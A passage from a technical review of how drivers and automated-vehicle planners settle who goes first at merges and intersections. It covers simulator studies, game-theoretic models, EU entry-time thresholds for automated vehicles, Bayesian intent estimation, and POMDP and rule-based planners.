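The speed effect is negative because a faster car due at the merge point at the same time as a slower one must still be farther from it. A driver's lead at a time t before the merge point is the projected headway minus t times the speed advantage, and dividing the two coefficients gives a t of 3.0 s. The formula in effect gives better odds of going first to whoever would be ahead 3.0 s before the merge point. When the projected arrivals were equal but one car was 0.8 m/s slower, the formula gives the slower driver a 94 per cent chance of going first.

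The speed effect would probably not be the same at a crossing. On the test track with the e-scooter, drivers who approached faster yielded less often at the same lead, which is the opposite effect. Timing also had a much stronger effect in the simulator, at about 11 in log-odds per second of offset, compared with about 1.5 on the track. Siebinga and colleagues point out that the view from above made speeds easier to judge and that each participant met the same partner 110 times. Both would make the outcome more predictable than it is between strangers on a road.

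They also measured how long it took to resolve the conflict, from the moment the drivers gained control until the cars were no longer on a collision course. Pairs took longest when neither driver had an advantage, and also took long when they differed only in speed. They were quickest when they differed only in headway. For cars at equal speed, the fitted model gives 1.6 s if neither driver had an advantage, 0.6 s if the driver who went first started 4 m ahead, and 2.6 s if that driver started 4 m behind. So conflicts also tend to take longer to resolve when the driver at a disadvantage goes first.

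Many drivers accelerated or braked as soon as they gained control, usually with one speeding up and the other slowing down, so they must have formed an expectation about the order while still in the tunnel. After that, they tended to hold a constant acceleration for a while and then change it abruptly. An observer could therefore see no change in acceleration for about a second before a driver suddenly changed plan.

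### Models with two reacting drivers

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) later tried to reproduce these encounters with two simulated drivers in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*. Each driver has a plan for its own speed and a belief about where the other car will be, based on that car's recent motion. The driver uses both to judge the risk of collision. If the perceived risk rises above the driver's own threshold, the driver makes a new plan, which changes the car's motion and therefore the other driver's belief. A driver with a high threshold does little and leaves the other driver to make room.

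The simulated pairs collided in 29 of 990 trials, almost the same number as the real pairs, and left an average gap of 4.8 m at the merge point, compared with 4.5 m for the real pairs. Headway and speed influenced who went first in the same directions as in the real trials, though the effect of speed was weaker in the simulation. The researchers had fitted the thresholds to the same experiment, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match with new drivers would be.

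The model's simulated drivers can also misunderstand each other. In one condition, one driver accelerated, then changed plan and braked just as the other braked in response to the acceleration. With both braking, the first had to stop completely. Real drivers had similar misunderstandings but never stopped completely. According to Siebinga and colleagues, the model would need changes before it could handle intersections where cars turn left and right.

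*A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions* (Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) simulates road users whose paths cross. They choose small changes of speed by weighing progress towards a goal against effort and the risk of collision. For cars, the penalty for being on a collision course grows with the square of the required deceleration. In one version, a road user changes speed only after enough noisy evidence in favour of the change has built up. In earlier experiments with two people walking on crossing paths, the one due to arrive first tended to speed up and the other slowed down. The model reproduced this pattern with suitable parameter values, and an initial difference in speed was enough to settle the order. However, Lin and colleagues searched for parameter values that would produce the known behaviour, so the result shows that such a mechanism is possible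 but not that people use it.

### Yielding as a game

Game theory can also describe two drivers whose best choices depend on each other. The table gives invented payoffs for cars A and B from the earlier example, in which A would arrive first and clear the zone only just before B. The best possible payoff is 0.

| | B proceeds | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A proceeds | A −10, B −10 | A 0, B −2 |
| A yields | A −4, B 0 | A −5, B −3 |

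If both drivers proceed, they risk a collision. A loses more by yielding than B does, because A is faster and would have to brake harder. If both yield, each loses a little more time because one of them still has to go first.

Two of the four outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver would do better by changing only their own choice. In one, A proceeds and B yields, and in the other, B proceeds and A yields. The payoffs alone do not determine which of the two will occur, so the theory predicts that one driver will yield but not which one.

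The arrival offset can help the drivers settle on one outcome. Because A is ahead, the total cost is lower if B yields (2 instead of 4). Both drivers can also see who is ahead, so each has some reason to expect the other to act on it. The merging pairs took longest when they had no difference in timing or speed to guide them. With an offset of several seconds, the drivers have almost nothing to settle, since A will have gone before B arrives. A priority rule can favor the opposite outcome, for instance if B comes from the right at an uncontrolled intersection.

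In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random with fixed probabilities. With these payoffs, A would proceed 27 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. B would proceed more often even though it arrives later and loses less by yielding, which is hardly believable. This happens because each driver's probability of proceeding has to make the other driver indifferent between proceeding and yielding.

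The data from the coupled simulator raise doubts about how well game-theoretic models describe drivers. Many of these models assume that drivers continuously choose the acceleration with the highest payoff, but drivers in the simulator held their acceleration constant for long stretches. Siebinga and colleagues also argue that personal differences in payoffs can matter only when the cars are closely matched, because in most conditions the same driver went first in every pair.

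### Drivers who do not always choose best

A less demanding version of the game, called quantal response equilibrium, assumes that drivers usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff), and each driver's expected payoff accounts for the other's mistakes. If λ is zero, drivers choose at random, and as λ grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

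In the game between A and B, λ = 0.2 gives A a 56 per cent chance of proceeding and B a 35 per cent chance. At λ = 0.5 the chances are 91 and 3 per cent. This is the only equilibrium, so when drivers make a moderate number of mistakes, the car that is ahead usually proceeds and the other yields. At λ = 1 the drivers are accurate enough for both stable outcomes to exist again.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted such a model to drone recordings from two intersections in Florida. Both have traffic lights, but the left-turning drivers had no green phase of their own and had to turn through gaps in oncoming traffic. In the model, each driver chooses an acceleration. The safety part of the payoff is the driver's own TTI plus the size of the arrival offset. The other parts reward a short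 remaining travel time and give the driver going straight a fixed bonus for having priority. A small neural network learned the weights, and λ could vary with distance to the conflict point.

On test data, the model correctly predicted the acceleration category for 78.8 per cent of decisions by left-turning drivers and 78.5 per cent of decisions by drivers going straight. It predicts each driver's next change of speed, with three options for the turning driver and five for the other, so these figures are not directly comparable with the accuracy of predicting who goes first. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier game model that predicted the simpler choice between turning and waiting with 82.1 per cent accuracy.

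The test was also fairly lenient. The data were 819 video frames, and frames from the same encounter resemble each other, so splitting the data by frame rather than by encounter would have made prediction easier. The researchers also kept the version of the network that scored best on the test data, which tends to inflate the result. They did not report the accuracy of always predicting the most common acceleration, or of the game with perfectly rational drivers.

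Their comparison with a perfectly rational model used simulated traffic instead. In 1,000 encounters with random starting positions and speeds, the fitted model produced 19 collisions, the perfectly rational one 23, and a version with the original, untrained settings 15. These differences could be due to chance. The fitted model got both cars through about a second sooner than the rational one, but that doesn't show that it predicts real drivers better.

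## Time thresholds for letting an automated vehicle enter

An AV waiting to cross a priority road does not have to predict whether the next driver will yield. It can assume that nobody will, and enter only if the other vehicle's time to the conflict point is longer than a set threshold. With a threshold of 4 s, it waits for a car that is 3 s away and goes ahead of one that is 5 s away. The rule needs only the other car's distance and speed. The threshold itself, though, rests on an assumption about how quickly the other driver can react and how hard that driver can brake. (Planners that estimate intent can accept a shorter time if the other driver seems to be yielding.)

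### The four-second draft

In 2021 the European Union circulated draft requirements that let an automated vehicle turn across oncoming traffic, or cross a road whose traffic had priority, only if the cars with priority stayed at least 4 s away from the point where the paths cross. The draft called this time TTC, though it is the other car's time to intersection.

In *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, Elli and Weast (2021), both then at Intel, objected that a fixed time does not account for how stopping depends on speed. At 30 km/h, 4 s corresponds to 33 m of clear road. They argued that gaps that long are uncommon in dense city traffic, so an AV often could not make a routine turn.

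With a fixed time of 4 s, faster drivers also have to brake harder. If a driver with priority takes 1.5 s to react, 2.5 s are left for braking. Stopping before the conflict point then requires a deceleration of 1.7 m/s² at 30 km/h, 2.8 m/s² at 50 km/h and 5.6 m/s² at 100 km/h, the last of which is close to emergency braking.

Elli and Weast proposed a threshold that rises with the speed v of the car with priority:

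threshold = v / (2β) + ρ

This is the earlier commitment condition with the other driver's reaction time ρ and braking β. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking of 6 m/s², the threshold at 30 km/h is 1.7 s, or 14 m.

Elli and Weast argued that this would improve traffic flow at nearly all speeds with the same level of safety. That conclusion depends heavily on the two values. A driver at 30 km/h who needs 1.5 s to react would have 0.2 s left and would have to brake at more than 20 m/s², about twice what a car can achieve on dry asphalt. Judging by the evidence TRL quotes, a reaction time of 1 s is probably too short for many ordinary drivers.

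The formula also leaves out how long the AV needs to cross. Suppose it starts from rest at the edge of a 3 m conflict zone, is 4.5 m long and accelerates at 2 m/s². It needs 2.7 s to clear the zone, and after 1.7 s it has moved less than 3 m. Elli and Weast wrote that their rule would not force the other driver into unwanted braking, but in this case the driver would have to brake or hit the AV. An AV already rolling at 30 km/h would clear the same zone in 0.9 s. Their objection therefore leaves out a reason for a fixed minimum at low speeds, which is that an AV starting from rest needs just as long to pull away when the other car is slow.

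### The threshold in the 2022 regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) dropped the fixed 4 s threshold. It governs type approval, in which authorities clear a vehicle model for the market, for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. For crossing traffic, it bases the threshold on the same three quantities that Elli and Weast used, but with braking of 3 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.5 s. The table shows the thresholds that Elli and Weast's formula gives for both sets of values.

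| Speed of the car with priority | 2021 draft | Elli and Weast's values | 2022 regulation's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.0 s (33 m) | 1.7 s (14 m) | 2.9 s (24 m) |
| 50 km/h | 4.0 s (56 m) | 2.2 s (30 m) | 3.8 s (53 m) |
| 70 km/h | 4.0 s (78 m) | 2.6 s (51 m) | 4.7 s (92 m) |

With the regulation's values, the threshold reaches the draft's 4 s at 54 km/h. The rule is more lenient than the draft below that speed and stricter above it. At ordinary city speeds, the threshold is much closer to the draft's than to what Elli and Weast wanted.

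Under the European Commission's text, traffic with priority should not have to slow down. An AV may cross with a time as short as the threshold only if the density of traffic justifies it. The values apply to dry roads in good condition, and only where no more specific traffic rule exists. If snow limited braking to 2 m/s², the same formula would give 5.0 s at 50 km/h. The threshold is closer to a default than an absolute limit, because a manufacturer may use other values if it documents them and shows, with supporting data from vehicles in service, that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

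Both the draft and the adopted rule measure the time to the point where the paths cross. A driver who stops with the front bumper at that point would already have hit an AV standing across the road. At 50 km/h, stopping a metre earlier takes braking of 3.1 m/s² instead of 3.0, so both versions slightly underestimate the braking needed to avoid a collision.

For an AV that turns into a road and joins the traffic on it, the threshold applies to the car coming up behind, and TTC is the distance between the two divided by the difference in their speeds. Elli and Weast proposed

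threshold = (v₁ + v₂) / (2β) + ρ

where v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds. They had complained that an AV merging at 20 km/h in front of a car at 50 km/h would need 33 m under the draft, a third of a typical city block. The regulation uses the same four quantities for this case, and its values in their formula give 4.7 s, or about 40 m. In their own example, the new threshold would be stricter than the one they called impractical.

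They also pointed out that the draft requires no distance between two cars travelling at the same speed, since neither is catching up with the other. Their formula has the same defect, because the TTC at equal speeds is infinite however close the cars are. An AV that merged a metre ahead of another car at the same speed would satisfy the formula. Any such rule also needs a minimum following distance.

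*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the braking and reaction values. In the part on turning and crossing, it replaced only the diagram of the distances. Its main purpose was to prepare automated valet parking for large-scale production, and it added tests for that use at up to 30 km/h. In one test, another vehicle with the right of way reaches a junction at about the same time as the AV, which must stop or yield.

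The 2022 requirements also drew on observed driving at urban and suburban unsignalised crossings. Researchers searched two large datasets of manoeuvres for the smallest separation that human drivers accepted. The average accepted risk was similar in both datasets, and only the most aggressive and most cautious drivers differed much. This similarity gives some reason to expect one threshold to suit more than one place, but it does not independently test the threshold, because the same observations helped to set it.

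### The moment at which the threshold applies

The regulation requires that the other car's time "never falls below" the threshold. Every car that drives through a crossing eventually falls below it, so the condition can apply only during part of the AV's manoeuvre. The time required at the start of the manoeuvre differs by several seconds depending on which part.

Suppose car A from the earlier example is an AV, 30 m from the conflict zone at 10 m/s, and car B has priority, 32 m away at 8 m/s. The threshold at B's speed is 2.8 s. B is 4.0 s away, so A passes the test now. But A will not enter the zone for another 3.0 s, and by then B will be 1.0 s away and its driver will no longer be able to stop. B would have to be 5.8 s away now to still be 2.8 s away when A enters. To still be 2.8 s away when A's rear bumper leaves the zone, B would have to be 6.6 s away now, or 53 m.

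An AV that approaches without stopping also has to decide while it can still give way. Elli and Weast state the distance it must keep as

distance = vρ + αρ² / 2 + (v + αρ)² / (2β)

where v, ρ and β now belong to the AV and α is the most it might accelerate during its own response time. If A needs 0.5 s to respond, might be accelerating at 1 m/s² and brakes at 3 m/s², the distance is 23.5 m. A must therefore decide about 2.4 s before it enters and 3.1 s before it is out of the way, and B may change speed in the meantime.

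*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) gives an entry rule for a crossing with a yield sign. The AV must first drive so that it can always stop before the crossing. It may enter only if the arriving vehicle has enough room for the farthest distance it could travel while the AV crosses, plus the distance it would then need to brake.

An AV starting from rest takes 2.7 s to cross in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car's driver needs a gap of 3.8 s to stop. To leave the driver enough room if the AV breaks down at any moment of the crossing, the car has to be about 6.5 s away when the AV enters. If the driver needs that room only at the moment of entry, 3.8 s is enough. An AV that pulls away normally is then clear about a second before the car arrives, but if it stalls halfway, the driver may have too little room to stop.

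The Commission's research service has published documents to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the regulation. Neither *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) nor a later addendum on testing with the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on the turning and crossing thresholds. Two manufacturers could therefore program entry times nearly 3 s apart and both believe that they comply.

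### Compared with the gaps that drivers accept

At Sävenäs, the Swedish crossing with a 50 km/h limit, drivers turning left were evenly split between going and waiting at lags of 4.75 to 7.8 s, all longer than a threshold of 3.8 s at the moment of entry. At Jung, where the limit is 70 km/h, the shortest even split was 5.0 s, and the threshold is 4.7 s. An AV that used the whole allowance would enter gaps that most of these drivers turned down. (Cars do not always travel at the limit, and the Swedish researchers had to assume when each driver decided, so the comparison is a rough one.)

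The difference makes sense because a human gap includes the crossing time, while the threshold covers only the time the other driver needs to stop. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) define an acceptable gap as one that gives the driver on the minor road time to accelerate from a stop and complete the turn or crossing. If the threshold has to hold until the AV is clear, the total of 6.5 s at 50 km/h falls within the range of even splits at Sävenäs.

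The threshold also leaves the driver with priority little room to brake comfortably. At 50 km/h, a driver who meets an AV at exactly the threshold and takes 1.5 s to react starts braking with 2.3 s left. On average, van der Horst's participants put the last safe moment for normal braking slightly earlier.

### Waiting time and safety

A longer threshold protects against slow reactions, measurement errors and drivers who speed up, but it makes the vehicle wait longer. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for automated vehicles, asks whether an automated vehicle's minimum time gap should be 2 s or 5 s, and whether waiting for a 10 s gap would seem too cautious.

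A standard result for random traffic gives an idea of the cost. If cars pass at an average rate of q per second, a gap is at least τ seconds long with probability e^(−qτ). The average wait until such a gap begins is

wait = (e^(qτ) − 1) / q − τ

| Gap required | Average wait, 600 cars an hour | Average wait, 1,200 cars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |
| 3.8 s | 1.5 s | 3.8 s |
| 5 s | 2.8 s | 7.9 s |
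| 6.5 s | 5.2 s | 16.7 s |
| 10 s | 15.8 s | 71.1 s |

The wait grows faster than the threshold, especially in dense traffic. At 1,200 cars an hour, raising the threshold from 3.8 to 6.5 s adds about 13 s to the average wait, and raising it further to 10 s adds another 54 s. Real cars travel in bunches with longer gaps between them, so actual waits will differ. Human drivers also accept shorter gaps the longer they wait, while an AV with a fixed threshold keeps requiring the same gap.

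Early AVs seem to have been fairly cautious. In *Comparison of safety and kinematic patterns of automated vehicles turning left*, Junghans, Krauns and colleagues (2021) compared an AV turning left in front of oncoming traffic with manually driven cars making the same turn. The AV turned very conservatively, and its post-encroachment times were very safe by comparison, as one would expect of any vehicle that accepts only long gaps. Post-encroachment time describes only the turns a vehicle makes, so it reflects the safety benefit of a long threshold but not the usable gaps the vehicle let pass.

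The choice of threshold matters when researchers use a threshold rule as the baseline for a more elaborate planner. Almost any planner will save time compared with a 10 s threshold and look safe compared with a 2 s threshold. Researchers can compare fairly by varying the threshold over a range and checking whether the new planner has fewer collisions for the same waiting time, or waits less for the same number of collisions.

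Vehicles can leave shorter gaps if they settle the order beforehand. Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built the strategy in *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* on responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of safe-distance rules for AVs. They let vehicles pass roughly in order of arrival but assigned the right of way explicitly, which allowed a smaller safety gap. They measured average delay and throughput in simulation and concluded that the strategy balances safety and efficiency. It works only if vehicles keep to the assigned order, which a human driver may not do.

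### Tests close to the limit

A threshold rule can fail even if its value is well chosen, because the software may measure the other car incorrectly or fail to carry out the crossing as planned. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tests Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots of the simulators Carla and LGSVL for such failures. It uses the most critical situations that a vehicle should still be able to handle, on the reasoning that success there implies success in easier ones. Testing an entry rule this way means placing the other car at the shortest distance at which entering is still safe.

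The tests revealed accidents, software failures and violations of traffic rules. Many of the defects depended on a precise combination of positions and speeds, which random simulation would seldom produce. Good average performance over thousands of random encounters is therefore weak evidence that an AV enters safely when the gap is barely long enough. The results cover driving in general and only the tested versions of the software, so they do not provide a failure rate for crossings.

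Tests can also be selected by how hard the AV would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses this measure to sort test situations from trivial to infeasible. When another vehicle cuts in, the situation is medium-risk if the AV must brake at 1.96 to 4.41 m/s², and infeasible if it must brake at more than 7.06 m/s². The EU's 3 m/s² would fall in the medium-risk band, although in the EU rule the human driver has to brake. For an unprotected left turn, one made through gaps in oncoming traffic, the scheme uses the AV's acceleration. It therefore accounts for the AV's own crossing time, which the EU threshold does not.

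### Crossings without standing priority

The EU threshold protects traffic that has priority over the AV. At an uncontrolled intersection with priority to the right, it can apply to a car from the right but not to one from the left, which must yield to the AV. Yet at the uncontrolled intersection in Limburg, an AV on the quieter road would often have met drivers who kept going when they had to yield. Elli and Weast use the maxim "Right of way is given, not taken", and note that a careful driver with priority may still yield to avoid a collision.

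Time to the conflict point is misleading at an all-way stop. A car standing at the line has a speed of zero, so its calculated time is infinite and the AV may always enter. But if that car is 3 m from the conflict point and pulls away at 2 m/s², it gets there in 1.7 s. The order in which the vehicles stopped is more useful. For this type of crossing, *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* has the AV record the exact time it stopped.

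Two AVs that each treat every other road user as having priority would wait for each other. If a human driver rolls forward to end a deadlock, the AV has to infer from the movement that the driver intends to go first, and a time threshold cannot do this.

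## Estimating another driver's intent inside a driving planner

An AV with a fixed entry threshold waits just as long for a driver who is slowing to let it through as for one who is not. If it could estimate whether the other driver will yield, it could enter sooner when the driver is slowing for it and hold back when a driver who ought to yield shows no sign of doing so. The AV has to base this estimate mostly on the other car's motion, and it usually has to act before the estimate is certain.

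### From a measured speed to a probability

Suppose car A from the earlier example is an AV at an uncontrolled intersection and car B comes from A's left, so B should yield. A is 30 m from the conflict zone at 10 m/s, and B is 32 m away at 8 m/s.

A's planner, the software that chooses A's speed, repeats the same steps several times a second. It updates its estimate of B's position and speed, then predicts when B will reach the zone under two assumptions. If B proceeds at its present speed, it arrives after 4.0 s, a quarter of a second after A has left. If B yields by braking at 0.8 m/s², it arrives after 5.5 s. The planner compares B's measured motion with both predictions and adjusts the probability of each. It then chooses an action for A and carries it out until the next round of measurements.

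Bayes' rule gives the adjusted probability. Let the probability that B yields be 0.6 before the measurement (the prior), perhaps from a logistic model of arrival offsets. Assume that a driver who is going to yield would be visibly braking by now with probability 0.7, and a driver who is going to proceed with probability 0.1. If A detects braking, the new probability (the posterior) is

P(yields) = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.42 / 0.46 = 0.91

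If A detects no braking, the same rule with 0.3 and 0.9 gives 0.18 / 0.54 = 0.33. Either result becomes the prior for the next round.

The values 0.7 and 0.1 hold only for one moment of the approach. A driver who is still 8 s away has no reason to brake yet, even if they intend to yield, so the absence of braking is almost no evidence of their intent. It is much stronger evidence once the driver is close to the last point where they could stop comfortably. Timing therefore affects both the prior and the weight given to each observation.

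Early evidence is also weak because the two predicted speeds are still close. After half a second, B should be travelling at 7.6 m/s if it is yielding and 8.0 m/s if it is not. With a typical measurement error of 0.3 m/s, a reading of 7.6 m/s favours yielding by only 2.4 to 1. After a full second, the predictions are 7.2 and 8.0 m/s, and a reading of 7.2 m/s favours yielding by 35 to 1. But if A needs 0.5 s to respond and brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it has only 0.8 s to decide whether to stop, so it must decide before the stronger evidence arrives.

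A planner can also become too confident by counting the same evidence repeatedly. If its sensors report the same braking twice within a tenth of a second and it multiplies the odds by 7 each time, the estimated probability of yielding rises to 0.99. The second report adds little, since a car that was braking a moment ago will usually still be braking. To avoid this, the model has to calculate how likely the new speed is given the previous one.

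### What a driver intends and what the rules expect

A driver's likely intent matters most when it conflicts with what the driver should do. *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2013) describes a warning system that compares the two. For each vehicle, the model estimates whether the driver intends to stop or go, and whether the driver should stop or go given the traffic rules and the current gaps. The hazard is the probability that a driver intends to go but should stop.

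The second part of the model uses arrival times. For a driver who has to give way, the model projects that driver's car and every vehicle with priority forward to the intersection at constant speed. It then takes the smallest interval between the driver's arrival and a later arrival by a vehicle with priority. Traffic law sets no minimum interval, so Lefèvre and colleagues used gap-acceptance models based on what drivers usually accept. If A had to give way to B, for instance, the interval would be 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 s. Few drivers would accept that, so the model would give a high probability that A should stop.

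As written, the calculation leaves out any priority vehicle that would arrive before the other driver, even by a fraction of a second. That vehicle may still be in the conflict zone when the other driver enters.

The model estimates the first part, the driver's intention, mainly from speed. It has typical speed profiles for drivers who are going to stop and drivers who are not, adjusted for the curve of the road and the driver's previous speed. It also assumes that drivers mostly comply with what is expected of them. An intention that matches the expectation stays the same at each step with probability 0.9, while one that conflicts with it has an even chance of changing. Without any information about a car's speed, repeating these steps would lead to a one in six chance that a driver who should stop intends to go, and a five in six chance that a driver who should go intends to go.

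So a change in the gap alone can greatly change the estimate of intent, before the driver has done anything. Lefèvre and colleagues set the 0.9 by hand and suggested learning it from data. A single value is unlikely to suit every crossing, since drivers broke the priority rule far more often at the uncontrolled intersection in Limburg than at the signed one.

They tested the system on 240 simulated collisions and 240 safe encounters at a crossing with stop signs on the minor road. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, it detected every collision and raised no false alarms. In 80 per cent of cases the alarm came at least 2 s before the collision. But the safe encounters were quite easy to classify, because the vehicles always passed the crossing point at least 3 s apart. It would be harder to classify a driver who crosses 1.5 s ahead of another car without much danger.

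Drivers who ran the stop sign were detectable about a second earlier, on average, than drivers who stopped and then pulled out too soon. The first group failed to slow down on the approach, but the second group looked normal until they accelerated.

In *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions*, Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2012) used an earlier version of the model to calculate how many of 320 simulated collisions a vehicle could still avoid after the alarm. They assumed that the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², that the equipment takes 0.4 s to respond, and that a driver who receives a warning takes another 1.4 s.

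| Response to the alarm | Collisions avoided, stop sign ignored | Collisions avoided, pulled out too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Offending car brakes automatically | 88.4% | 98.2% |
| System warns the offending driver | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Car with priority brakes automatically | 75.2% | 30.3% |
| System warns the driver with priority | 20.7% | 3.0% |

The third row applies to an AV with priority. The AV can brake without waiting for a human reaction, but on these figures it would still hit most of the cars that stopped and then pulled out in front of it. Better inference from speed cannot help much, because the other car is stationary until it pulls out. Instead, the AV would have to approach more slowly whenever a waiting driver might go.

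The 2012 version also ran in two real cars that exchanged their positions by radio. In 90 staged encounters, the warned driver always braked in time. Those drivers expected the alarm, and the cars with priority kept to 40 km/h. The trials therefore show that the system works on real equipment, but they don't show how many ordinary collisions it would prevent.

### Choosing an action before the answer is clear

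A probability of 0.91 still leaves a 9 per cent chance that the other driver will go. Whether the AV should accept that depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether the AV can wait for more evidence. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, accounts for both in one calculation. It describes the possible situations (including those the AV cannot observe directly, such as intent), the available actions, how each action changes the situation, what the sensors would detect, and a reward or penalty for each result. The AV assigns a probability to every possible situation and updates this set of probabilities, called its belief, as it gathers evidence. It then looks for the action with the best expected total reward over the next several steps.

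This example uses the earlier belief that B yields with probability 0.6. The planner assigns a penalty of 10 units if A stops, and 50 if both cars go and A has to brake very hard. A can also slow down slightly, for a penalty of 1, and check whether B brakes before deciding whether to go.

| A's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Go now | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| Stop now | 10 |
| Slow slightly, then decide | 1 + 0.04 × 50 + 0.54 × 10 = 8.4 |

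In the last row, A goes if it detects braking and stops otherwise. The 0.04 is the chance that B brakes for a moment and then proceeds anyway, and the 0.54 is the chance that A detects no braking. Slowing is the best choice because it gives A information about B's intent, even though it does not get A across sooner. If the penalty for a conflict were 1,000 units instead of 50, A would have to be 99 per cent sure before going, and one sighting of braking would not be enough.

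A real planner has to look further ahead, but with three actions and two possible observations, each step multiplies the number of branches by six, giving 46,656 after six steps. Researchers therefore sample only some of the possible futures. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017) does this for an AV that starts from a stop at an unsignalised crossing and chooses its acceleration for a left or right turn. Kollarcik and Hanzalek (2024), in *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, use another approximate method, the Adaptive Belief Tree, for an AV that must cross without priority.

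*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, 2025) compares three POMDP methods with a set of fixed traffic rules. The system advises a human driver to stop, yield or go, but an AV could use the same calculation. It represents timing only by the order in which the other vehicles arrive, which it may get wrong when two arrive almost together. All four planners ran on the same 60 simulated scenarios, with up to three other vehicles, as well as pedestrians, sensor errors and blocked views. About a third were deliberately difficult, with more simultaneous arrivals and more drivers running stop signs.

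| Planner | Runs without a collision | Intent predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 61.7% | 84.3% |
| QMDP | 93.3% | 86.2% |
| DESPOT | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| POMCP | 98.9% | 85.8% |

The QMDP planner assumes that all uncertainty will be gone after the next step, so it never slows down just to learn more. The DESPOT and POMCP planners sample possible futures, including what the vehicle might observe along the way. According to the table, the fixed rules predicted intent about as well as the other planners but led to far more collisions. This would mean that the main benefit came from allowing for a wrong prediction rather than from predicting better. But the article's text gives the fixed rules an intent accuracy below 60 per cent, which would contradict this explanation. The text also gives POMCP a collision-free rate of about 97.5 per cent.

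The advantage over fixed rules is too large to be due to chance, but with 60 scenarios, the differences among the three POMDP methods could easily be chance. The delay results are harder to use, because a real car needs several seconds to cross, yet all vehicles supposedly cleared the intersection in an average of 1.04 s with the fixed rules and 0.50 to 0.77 s with the others. The other drivers behave randomly within set limits, and Tiwari and colleagues don't describe them reacting to the advised car. This favors planners that mainly avoid other cars over planners that rely on others to give way.

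### A planner for priority to the right

A planner can also infer yielding without calculating probabilities. In *Event Discrete Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Non-Signalized Intersections*, Leyer, Weinreuter and Heizmann describe a planner from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) for crossings with priority to the right. The AV is always in one of eleven states, most of which come in pairs, one for going ahead and one for holding back. Defined events move it from one state to another, so an engineer can trace every decision to a particular condition, which is difficult when a planner samples thousands of futures.

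The table gives the target speeds for an AV going straight.

| Distance to the intersection | Going ahead | Holding back | When the AV can change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 25 m | 8.3 m/s | 6 m/s | On reaching 40 m |
| 25 to 10 m | 7.5 m/s | 5 m/s | On reaching 25 m |
| Under 10 m | 6.5 m/s | Stops before the crossing | At any time, if it can still stop |

In the first two zones, only vehicles with priority over the AV matter. The AV goes ahead if it can rule out such a vehicle, or if it will leave the conflict zone at least 2.5 s before the other vehicle gets there and with at least 10 m to spare. If a building hides the road to the right, the AV cannot rule out such a vehicle and holds back.

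If B came from the right, A's lead of 0.25 s would be far too short, so A would slow down. A would go first only if B were at least 6.25 s away. At this stage, the KIT planner is about as cautious as the EU threshold when that threshold has to hold until A enters or leaves the zone.

As the AV nears the crossing, its planner starts estimating whether other drivers will yield. If a driver with priority has been standing at the edge for more than 2 s, the AV treats this as an offer to let it go first. It counts a driver who has to yield as yielding if their car has stopped near the crossing, or if the car is moving at less than 2 m/s and braking hard enough to stop in time. In the second case, the AV must still be able to stop with braking of 4.5 m/s², in case the driver changes their mind. Even before it has judged whether the other driver will yield, the AV may keep going while it can still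 stop at a comfortable 2.5 m/s². Stopping that way from 6.5 m/s takes 8.5 m, so the AV can put off the judgement until it is about that close.

In a deadlock, the AV waits for a random time and then moves. If another vehicle starts at the same moment, the AV stops again and picks a new random waiting time. The randomness makes it less likely that two AVs with the same software will keep starting together.

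Leyer and colleagues simulated 1,200 encounters at each of 46 intersections, 17 of them modelled on real ones in Karlsruhe, with five to eight vehicles in each encounter. Some of the other drivers took priority they did not have, gave up priority they did have, or slowed down and then sped up to go first. The AV had no collisions in 55,200 runs, so the true rate in this simulation is very likely below 1 in 18,000. On the standard four-way crossing, the AV took 17.9 s on average to get from 30 m before the intersection to 10 m beyond it. Leyer and colleagues tested no other planner on the same traffic, so it is unclear how much of this delay was due to the AV's caution and how much to the other vehicles.

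The simulated drivers reacted to the AV because they ran a simplified version of its program. They could see every other vehicle, and once they decided to go, they never stopped. Their failure to stop caused the 11 collisions among them and made them harder for the AV to deal with. In other respects they were easier than people, since they judged gaps and priority by much the same rules as the AV. The result is good evidence that the program is consistent and can handle the rule-breaking its designers thought of, but weaker evidence that it infers human drivers' intent correctly.

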